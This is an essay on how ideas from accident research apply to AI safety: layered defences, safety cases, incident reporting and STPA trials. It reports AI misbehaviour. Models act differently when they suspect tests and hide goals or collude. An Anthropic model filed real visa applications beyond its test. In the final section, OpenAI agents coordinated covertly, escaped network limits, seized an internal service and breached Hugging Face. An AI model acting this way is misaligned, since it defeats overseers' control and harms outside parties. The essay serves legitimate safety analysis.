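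The difference doesn't have to involve deceit either. A model may treat an artificial scenario as an exercise, as a person might, and take risks in it that it would avoid elsewhere. Hendrycks and Mazeika follow ordinary usage in risk analysis and define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a weakness. Safety engineers, who deal mainly with hazards, can announce a test and measure as much as possible, while security engineers, who deal mainly with threats, may need to conceal it. Which approach suits a particular model depends on why it behaves differently when it suspects a test, which may not be clear from its behaviour alone.

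## Ideas that crossed and changed meaning

Some ideas from accident research are now common in AI safety. AI companies describe their protections as layers, governments ask for incident reports, and several papers on catastrophic risk mention Perrow. But the people who borrowed these ideas have often changed them, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes apparently without noticing.

### Layered defences

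The British psychologist James Reason compared an organization's protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. His slices included training, maintenance and managers' decisions as well as alarms and barriers, so a hole could come from a budget cut made years before the accident.

AI researchers usually treat the Swiss cheese model as another name for defence in depth, the engineering practice of using multiple layers of protection. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on keeping dangerous knowledge out of language models, equates the two and cites Reason. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core principles, and Google DeepMind refers to it in its plans against misuse. Yet *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

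As with AI agents that vote on whether an action is safe, the answer depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three layers, and each misses it 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 0.1%. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a language that none of the filters handles well. The joint failure rate is then

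P = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

Here c is the probability of the shared cause, 1%, and each q is the probability that a layer fails when that cause is absent, about 9.1%. P is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the rate for independent layers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws its lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, likewise argues that even a small shared cause can account for most of the joint failures of two barriers.

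Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the combined failure rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Replacing one of the three layers with a much worse one, which fails 30% of the time but doesn't share that weakness, would reduce it to about 0.55%. This is why engineers prefer barriers that use different technologies, signals and power supplies.

Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating, and the programs failed together significantly more often than expected if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. When they ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million random inputs, at least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared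 with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues had the programs vote in threes, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once. The benefit may also shrink as AI models become more capable, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports evidence that different models' errors then become more correlated.

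Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far alignment techniques share weaknesses. As far as they knew, nobody had studied this question specifically. They assessed seven techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, including a sudden jump in AI capability, a model that starts hiding its goals early in training, and collusion between AI systems.

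The three cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. The first trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, the second replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three adjust the same kind of pretrained model and depend on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

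Debate and representation engineering are techniques of moderate cost that complement each other. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which may expose a model that hides its goals but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it avoids the risk of collusion, though a deceptive model might evade it. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two, if possible.

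The two most expensive techniques seem to have the fewest weaknesses, but companies have less incentive to use them. One is "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems. (Dung and Mai are inconsistent about amplification, saying in one place that it escapes early deception and in another that it may not.)

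These are two researchers' judgements, and a list of shared weaknesses doesn't give a value for c. Dung and Mai also considered only ways of training or altering a model, leaving out monitoring, testing and governance, which they consider promising layers because these work so differently. Most of Reason's slices were of that kind. A sealed network still protects outsiders when training has failed.

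A model that recognizes tests is a plausible shared cause of failure. It could get past the company's own evaluation and an outside team's, and then past any safety argument that relied on both. Talk of layers does harm when it lets a company count these as three separate protections. *Deep Ignorance* sets a better example by measuring two protections together. The first removed dangerous material from a model's training data, and the second disrupted the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. The second protection helped against attacks that supply a few examples in the prompt, but added little against people who tamper with the model itself.

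### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear sites had used similar documents for decades when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case showing that it understood its own hazards, rather than merely follow detailed rules.

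For frontier AI, the burden of proof is the most attractive part. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), the survey with six references to accident research, recommends that companies give a positive argument for safety before they begin training a model.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how people build safety cases for AI. These usually consist of a claim, an argument and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot break into a well-defended company. They would argue that the test networks are easier to enter than real ones, so a model that fails on them would also fail in reality, and give the test results as evidence.

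Such "inability" arguments differ from the older safety case, since an oil company can't argue that its platform is incapable of catching fire. These arguments are useful, but a more capable model can invalidate them. A weak test result may also mean only that the testers failed to bring out the model's full capabilities.

Lee and colleagues give several reasons why classical safety cases fit AI badly. Engineers specify what an aircraft should do before they build it, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. An organization that builds a product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice. Testers often lack a correct answer to compare the model's output with, so they argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces.

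An argument that compares each release only with the one before can permit a gradual decline in safety. If each release may be up to 5% riskier than the last, ten releases could raise the risk by 63% without any of them failing the comparison. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline would prevent this.

Critics such as Leveson have long said that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's recent safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

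The AI version doesn't remove this problem. Lee and colleagues describe a claim as "an idea that someone is trying to convince someone else is true", which is close to what worries the critics. They propose software to help developers build a case and update it after each round of testing. The software would keep the case current, but it might also lead fewer people to think about it. They also propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check that the case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic. Even a consistent case can omit the danger that matters, as the Nimrod's did.

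A better safeguard would be to pay a separate team to write the case against the system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a similar approach, in which independent groups assume a major safety claim is wrong and try to prove it.

As Dobbe objected, it is hard to supply the "stated setting" for a general-purpose model. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Such a system has a definite use and owner, so its safety case can be much closer to the original idea than one for the underlying model.

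### Perrow and the high reliability researchers

Writers on AI often cite Perrow and the high reliability researchers together, even though the two sides disputed for years whether good management can prevent the worst accidents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing human extinction, instead contrasts them. It says Perrow's theory implies that we should expect catastrophes if AI turns the whole world into a tightly coupled, complex system, while the high reliability literature suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident.

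*ARCHES* names both of Perrow's conditions, and it notes that he blamed Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl on serious failures by managers, a point many authors miss. It doesn't mention the doubt about whether the high reliability organizations were tightly coupled.

*ARCHES* also applies the theories on a far larger scale. Perrow classified plants and industries rather than the whole world, and the Berkeley researchers observed organizations over years, whereas *ARCHES* asks whether extremely powerful AI could stay safe indefinitely. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year has a 99.7% chance of getting through 30 years without one, but only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000. A good record over 30 years is therefore weak evidence that a system could stay safe indefinitely.

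Hendrycks and colleagues present the theories in consecutive sections, first on why accidents are hard to avoid and then on organizations that avoid them, without mentioning a dispute. Their summary of Perrow says that accidents are inevitable in complex systems but leaves out tight coupling. They then extend the idea to asbestos and thalidomide, whose harms took years to discover but didn't come from interacting failures.

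The practical conclusion changed too. Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues tell organizations to stop accidents from growing into catastrophes. They recommend both loose coupling, which Perrow would have favored, and redundancy, which he distrusted. They also warn that the habits of high reliability organizations are not a complete solution and that AI will require going beyond them.

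*Epistemic Norms* states both of Perrow's conditions in one sentence and concludes that AI safety needs institutionalized scepticism, which Perrow would have thought insufficient for some systems. The paper treats high reliability research more carefully, acknowledging that this research concerns organizations and explaining how to translate it into duties for researchers. But it compares deference to expertise with inviting outside experts to criticize a result, whereas on an aircraft carrier the relevant expert might be the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck.

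Two less ambitious texts preserve more of the argument. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the machine learning researcher Dietterich explains that high reliability research began partly as a reaction to Perrow. He argues that people and AI together must function as a high reliability organization when the stakes are high, which keeps the idea close to its original use. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) responds to Perrow's claim that dangerous systems need central and local control at the same time by arguing that an organization can centralize its policies and culture while leaving decisions to people on the spot. High reliability researchers gave the same answer, and the paper doesn't say that Perrow rejected it.

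Some of these texts report the disagreement, but none explains why it was so hard to settle. The omission does little harm when a paper's argument doesn't depend on the theory. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, write that normal accident theory implies severe incidents are inevitable in complex systems such as general-purpose AI. Their case for reporting incidents would be just as good without Perrow's theory, because incidents are already happening. The omission matters more when someone is deciding whether to build a dangerous system at all, because an executive can cite aircraft carriers and a critic can cite Three Mile Island without either having to answer the other.

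### Reporting incidents and near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, created in 1975, lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others share such experiences across the industry.

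Wei and Heim attribute much of the success of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to the protection it gives people who report. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. Pilots had less reason to fear NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid the penalty. There are exceptions, notably for crimes. The regulator also involved the industry early in designing the system. People have since filed more than two million reports.

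The emphasis on near misses makes sense because they are much more common than disasters, so an organization that learns only from serious injuries ignores most of its evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

These features don't guarantee success. The US railway regulator set up a confidential system on the same model, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

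The AI schemes mostly collect a different kind of report.

| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and other staff | NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines |
| EU AI Act | AI providers | National regulators |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, and the public through a hotline | State government |
| White House process | AI laboratories | Federal officials |
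| AI Incident Database | Anyone | A private organization that publishes the entries |

In aviation, an individual can report a mistake without the employer's permission. Most government reporting schemes for AI instead require a company to report its own failures to an authority that may act against it. None appears to combine confidentiality, limited immunity and an operator with no power to punish. The AI Incident Database is independent of regulators but relies heavily on press reports. In one recent entry, a police officer used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. Such entries can raise awareness of harm, but they rarely include what engineers noticed beforehand.

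The schemes also miss serious events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses how OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face during a test. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and companies are more willing to cooperate because it has no regulatory power.

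US federal policy was changing quickly in late 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and eventually submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

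Mandatory disclosure has its own advantages. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

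Accountability and learning usually need separate systems, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. Calling a disclosure law "aviation-style" does harm if legislators conclude that they no longer need a confidential reporting system as well. Such a system would be difficult to build in AI, where companies compete fiercely and most staff lack the unions that helped run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

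The range of possible reporters is also much wider than in aviation. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A developer might never learn that someone had used its model this way, so a system that takes reports only from developers would miss it. Pesticide reporting may be a better precedent than aviation reporting. Wei and Heim describe a network in which farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres all submit reports.

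### Two meanings of resilience

Resilience engineers use "resilience" to mean people's capacity to adapt. In machine learning, the word often means that a model keeps behaving properly when given corrupted or hostile input, which other papers call robustness. Woods has distinguished the two meanings for years. He counts robustness as one of several things people mean by "resilience" and argues that a robust system can still fail suddenly when it meets something its designers didn't anticipate.

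Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 known attacks. A machine learning researcher could reasonably call it 99% resilient to those attacks. A resilience engineer would be more interested in the next attack, which isn't on the list. They would ask who would notice that it had worked, whether those people could restrict the model that night, and whether the team would be too busy with a release to investigate. The 99% figure doesn't measure any of this, and a company could raise it while cutting the staff who would respond.

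Some AI governance researchers use the other word, "robustness", for something close to the engineers' meaning. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha uses it for the ability of institutions to keep working and adapt when their assumptions fail. He finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and include little about how companies and governments would coordinate after a failure. He proposes a public registry where both would file plans in advance, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit.

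The proposal still only partly fits what the engineers mean by resilience, because the registry starts from a library of scenarios and the next failure may match none of them. But Mengesha wants participants to reveal the reasoning behind their plans, which could help them improvise together when the plans don't fit.

The difference in vocabulary is mostly harmless among specialists, since a robustness researcher does not need to study control rooms. It can mislead anyone looking for links between the fields, because a paper with "resilience" in its title may not draw on resilience engineering at all. The confusion becomes dangerous if a regulator asks about a company's resilience and accepts a score for the company's model as the answer.

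### A rule for borrowing

It is better to judge a borrowed idea by whether the new setting provides the condition that made it work originally, or an adequate substitute, than by how closely it follows the original. The railway system copied aviation closely and attracted few companies, while *Epistemic Norms* turned advice for organizations into duties for researchers and may have produced something useful. The borrower can change almost everything else if that condition or a substitute is present. When it is missing, or nobody has checked for it, the familiar name will make people more confident than they should be.

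A check on a safety measure should be able to show that the measure isn't working. A company that relies on layers of protection can count how often they miss the same attack, and a regulator can ask what the team arguing against a safety case found. An agency that opens a confidential reporting line can see whether engineers use it. If a year passes without a report, the most likely explanation is that engineers don't trust the line.

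## Attempts to join the two fields

A few people have tried to bring accident research and AI safety together. They have had more success with safety engineering, which has diagrams and procedures a software team can follow, than with the study of organizations.

### Dietterich's proposal

Thomas Dietterich, who attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, writes in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) that he discovered high reliability research through Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, a book about weapons. The book describes how the US cruiser Vincennes, equipped with the automated Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The Navy then overhauled its training of Aegis crews and adopted many high reliability practices. Scharre suggested that only a high reliability organization could use an autonomous weapon safely.

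Dietterich wanted people and AI to form a high reliability organization together, and he turned several habits of such organizations into technical requirements. They hire people with varied training so that someone will question the obvious interpretation of an event. Similarly, he wanted an AI system to combine several different models, so that an error in one is less likely to decide the outcome. Crews also practise improvising, so he favoured software that plans as events unfold over software that follows a fixed policy.

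Dietterich also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't be highly reliable. Over 15 deployments of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich calls this a false alarm rate of 91.3%, which is the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of innocent passers-by who were flagged. A team with time to examine each match could probably handle the roughly 180 alarms per deployment, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone believed to be armed, couldn't check a match carefully.

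His most ambitious suggestion was that AI should monitor the organization for overconfidence, complacency and similar problems, with the same power to halt operations as any human member. Whether that would help depends on how often the AI is wrong. If nine in ten of its stops were mistaken, as with the South Wales alarms, the crew would soon start overriding it.

Other AI researchers also drew on this literature. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* combined high reliability theory with Perrow's theory and with ideas from AI safety about the particular risks of more intelligent systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors cited high reliability research in 2021 and 2023. These researchers may not have got the idea from Dietterich, and nobody seems to have built and tested the combined organization he described.

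### Workshops and conferences

One series of AI safety workshops began in 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a conference on the safety of computer systems, and two more began in 2019 at the AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI. They gave safety engineers and AI researchers somewhere to publish together. Nobody seems to have analysed who attended, but sociologists who study control rooms would have had little reason to go to a computing conference.

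Safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby wrote a paper for the UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 conference. They call themselves outsiders to AI, although they first wrote about its assurance more than 35 years earlier. They describe eight steps in engineering a system such as an aircraft's flight controls, including analysing the hazards, checking that the safety requirements cover them, and verifying that the finished system meets those requirements. They say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that the errors were in the requirements, sometimes because of wider organizational failures.

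One paper found that the AI safety frameworks of companies and governments relied on weak checks such as red-teaming and dealt with problems by adjusting the model, which it compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. Even "Guaranteed Safe AI", a family of approaches that aims for quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour, explicitly covered only three of the eight steps it assessed and left out hazard analysis.

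Organizational research played a much smaller part in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby mention normal accidents and high reliability organizations in only one sentence, when discussing where to draw a system's boundaries. They call the two "complementary views", though Perrow did not see them that way.

People have also moved between the fields in the other direction. In March 2026 Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote about an MIT workshop on STAMP, the accident model behind Leveson's methods. He objected that the phrase "AI safety" treats AI as a whole system when it is only a component of one. He advised people to start building safe systems instead of waiting for AI to be safe (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

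### First impressions of the methods

Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University and her co-authors, several of them at Google, have done much of the practical work. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews in the summer of 2022 with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers spent about five minutes explaining each of two methods and ten minutes discussing it.

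One was STPA, whose users first decide which losses they want to prevent, then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they ask whether harm could result from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for the wrong length of time. An order to halt a test, for example, could come too late or end too soon. Finally, they work out why each harmful case might happen.

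The other was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method in which engineers list what each part or step should do and how it could fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. (The interview paper prints the detection scale backwards, which would make the most obvious failures look the most dangerous.) The ranking can mislead, because a catastrophe that scores 10 for severity and 1 for the rest gets 10, while a nuisance that scores 3 on everything gets 27.

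The interviewees liked the structure that both methods offered. They thought FMEA did not cover the people around a model well enough, and that STPA covered them better but would be harder to learn. They also doubted that either would work for a model with no defined use. One said it was very difficult to get machine learning teams to "write down a model of the entire system", which STPA requires in its second step.

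They expected more trouble from their employers than from the methods. Companies rewarded product teams for launches, and people who found a risk often couldn't make anyone fix it. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person to use them. Accident researchers would recognize the complaints about launch pressure and about warnings that never reach anyone with authority.

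These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. Only two of them were engineers, and nobody tried either method on a real project.

### Trials on AI products

The researchers then tried both methods themselves on software that generates pictures from written descriptions. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. They examined three stages: the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with filters for prompts and images, and a filmmaker's use of the product to make a storyboard. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each stage.

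FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 possible failures at the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe commands, for a total of 47 problems each, with some overlap. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalized groups, and the product would then work less well for artists from those groups. The researchers hadn't seen this problem discussed before.

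STPA also found problems between teams. For instance, ethics staff might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. A test of the finished model might show that the filters were bad, but not that the requirements had arrived late.

The equal totals are weak evidence about which method is better. The same person led both analyses using the same information, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their findings against published work, which can show whether a problem is already known but not whether the company's usual tests would have caught it.

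For *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani worked with Dobbe and AJung Moon to apply STPA to three products: image generators again, a Dutch program that predicts sepsis in premature babies, and a Canadian one that learns how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes. They met with two researchers monthly for eight months to discuss the insulin program, but relied mainly on a published paper for the sepsis program.

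They had to adapt the method to count losses that involve no injury, such as a loss of privacy or creativity. They also found that a component's role could change. A doctor is normally free to ignore the sepsis alarm, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alarm in effect controls the doctor. Traditional STPA assumes that a system's abilities are fixed, but retraining or wider use can change what an AI system does after engineers have designed its safeguards.

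Their best argument for the method is that an audit of the sepsis model alone might find its accuracy acceptable, even though a doctor who misunderstood the alarm could still make the wrong diagnosis. That is plausible, but they didn't carry out such an audit. A trial in which doctors used the program might have revealed the same problem, and such trials are a fairly ordinary way to evaluate medical software.

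The researchers tested their written guidelines with students on a graduate course in responsible AI, not with a company's product team. They also acknowledge that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, so it handles joint decisions and social influence badly. These two topics are a large part of what organizational researchers study.

### STPA and AI agents

In 2025, Mylius applied STPA to an AI company that uses an agent that may not be trustworthy for its own research. Some of the problems he identified had organizational causes. For example, security staff might detect a serious incident but lack the authority to shut the agent down while research managers want a project finished.

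Other researchers had sketched a safety case for the same scenario, and Mylius identified several factors that he thought would strengthen it. But the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so it was easy to improve on. He traced the causes of only four unsafe commands, and he doesn't claim that another systematic method would have missed what he found.

To show how much work the method takes, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and knowing about these beforehand "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" at Google. This is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services rather than AI, and the estimate was made after the incidents.

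*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help operators find ways they could lose control of an AI system. Its example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. So far the prompts cover only a simple arrangement in everyday operation. They don't fully cover groups of agents, self-improving systems, or systems with no single controller, which include many of the cases that most worry AI safety researchers. Barrett and colleagues set alignment aside and leave open whether the approach would work for AI as capable as people.

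The two fields also use the word "control" differently, as Mylius warns. In AI safety it often means safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to cause harm. In STPA it covers almost any command or constraint, including a manager's instruction to an engineer.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) took the method furthest towards working software in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They imagine an agent that can read a calendar, change events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues.

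To prevent this, Doshi and colleagues asked what each person affected would value and treated the opposite as a loss. The user values privacy and the user's colleagues value prompt notice, so leaks and delays both count as losses. They turned these losses into two requirements, and then into precise rules: private details must never reach an email to someone who isn't entitled to them, and the agent must email every attendee after it changes an event. Separate software would check each action before the agent carried it out, so nobody would have to trust the agent to obey.

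Doshi and colleagues tested the rules with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model of a system for counterexamples. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but none once they were added. The result covers only their model, over a limited number of steps, and it depends on accurate labels. If the calendar labels a medical appointment as public, the rules will let it through. They had not yet built software to enforce the rules.

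The calendar example also shows how much of Leveson's method can be lost. It keeps only the part that a program could enforce, and leaves out managers, deadlines and staff who might switch the checks off because they find them annoying.

People are also using AI to do the analysis. STPA is labour-intensive, and Mylius expects language models to do some of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool built for this purpose, and counts the engineer on call as part of the system. The hazards include a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. According to the paper, such hazards never come up in classical STPA, but they were found by asking STPA's usual questions about a new kind of system.

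### The comparison nobody has made

| Trial | System | What the researchers compared their results with |
|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues, 2023 | Image generator used by artists | Published literature |
| *From Silos to Systems* | Sepsis warning, insulin dosing, image generator | Literature and experts' views |
| Mylius | Agent inside an AI company | An incomplete safety case |
| Doshi and colleagues | Calendar agent | The same formal model without the rules |

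None of these trials compared the borrowed method with ordinary AI evaluation of the same system. They show that people can apply STPA to AI and that it identifies plausible hazards, some of them organizational, but not that a company would learn more from 12 hours of STPA than from 12 more hours of red-teaming.

A fair comparison of STPA with a company's normal tests wouldn't be very expensive. Two teams could have equal time and the same information, with one using STPA and the other the normal tests, and each could seal its list of expected problems. After the product had been in use for six months, someone from neither team would compare both lists with what had gone wrong. The comparison would suit a low-stakes product, since problems that could endanger lives shouldn't be kept sealed.

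The comparison should also count false warnings. Suppose five problems occur. One team listed 47 possible problems and predicted four of the five, while the other listed 12 and predicted three. The first team predicted one more problem but gave 43 false warnings, compared with nine from the second. Which list is more useful depends on how serious the extra problem was and how much work each warning caused.

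The trials also depend on a small group of people. Rismani led three of the studies, and Dobbe co-wrote one of them. Kroll and Andrew Smart, who worked on the interviews, later co-wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*. Mylius shared his experience with Barrett's group. These people have shown that individuals can work across both fields, but much of this research might stop if a few of them changed jobs.

### The 2026 agenda on risk management

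Some researchers see AI safety as a continuation of older safety work. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that research on robustness shares many concerns with reliability engineering, and that research on safe learning shares many with control theory. They want AI safety to reconnect with those traditions. These shared concerns give the two groups something to talk about, but they aren't evidence that the groups already talk to each other.

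*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) has a more practical aim: to list unsolved problems in five stages of risk management (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation) and who should work on them. Its 29 contributors followed the structure of international standards, which should help safety engineers navigate the paper. It also cites Leveson and reports that system safety methods have been used comparatively little in frontier AI.

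Most of the contributors' listed affiliations are AI or AI governance groups, and none is a centre for accident research. Ziosi and colleagues also left out communication, monitoring and record-keeping, which some frameworks call risk governance, to keep the project manageable. The omission is understandable, but organizational researchers know a good deal about whether warnings are passed on and whether anyone acts on them.

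The agenda distinguishes three kinds of problems: those on which experts disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees what to do but organizations don't do it. More experiments on models are unlikely to explain the third kind. Vaughan and the Berkeley researchers spent years on questions of that sort, so their work still has a natural place in the agenda.

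### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

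The arrangement resembles accident researchers' fieldwork in some ways. An evaluator who stays for months can follow a decision from the first warning to the release and publish an account the company dislikes. The comparison with banks is limited because METR lacks a bank examiner's legal powers.

All four organizations are known for testing AI models or studying how they work. Some of their staff may have other training, but accident research requires skills that this work doesn't usually teach, such as interviewing people at every level of a hierarchy or reconstructing a near miss from conflicting accounts. Someone who sat with a team during the week of a release would probably notice if it skipped some of the tests in a hurry, but an evaluator who reads only the policy and the results might not.

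An engineer will describe such a shortcut only if the evaluator can keep the engineer's name from managers. Evaluators who stay a long time may also come to find the company's compromises reasonable, a problem Perrow saw in the Berkeley project. Moving evaluators between companies would help. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare how they handle the same kind of warning, if the confidentiality terms allow it. It would need interviewers as well as people who can test models.

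## What the separation has cost each field

To show that the separation has done harm, someone would need evidence that one field had a relevant finding at the time, that the other didn't use it, and that using it would probably have changed the result.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

The best-known example comes from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers and toes when they get cold. Researchers had found that these patients tend to have thick blood, platelets that clump easily, and blood vessels that constrict too readily. Diet researchers had found that fish oil thins the blood, makes platelets less likely to clump, and relaxes the vessels. The two groups didn't cite each other, and apparently nobody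 had suggested in print that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson made the connection by reading both sets of papers.

Researchers could learn from reading that the finding existed and that nobody had used it, but they needed a trial to learn whether patients had lost anything as a result. In a trial published in 1989, fish oil delayed the loss of circulation in people who had Raynaud's by itself, but not in people whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease.

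Nobody can rerun an accident with and without a piece of knowledge, so the claim that a finding would have changed the result usually rests on judgement. A cost is shown if there is good evidence that a finding was known, that it went unused, and that using it would have changed the result. A cost is plausible if a known finding went unused and there is a specific reason to think it would have helped, and speculative if there is no such reason.

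### Nine weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report mostly describe what the agents did but also show when people at the company noticed.

The agents were supposed to work separately, and many were not supposed to have internet access. During training in May they began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software, and some used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service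 and it failed. The next day the security team discovered that agents had taken control of the service, and it spent two days rebuilding it and closing the routes it knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. They got into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

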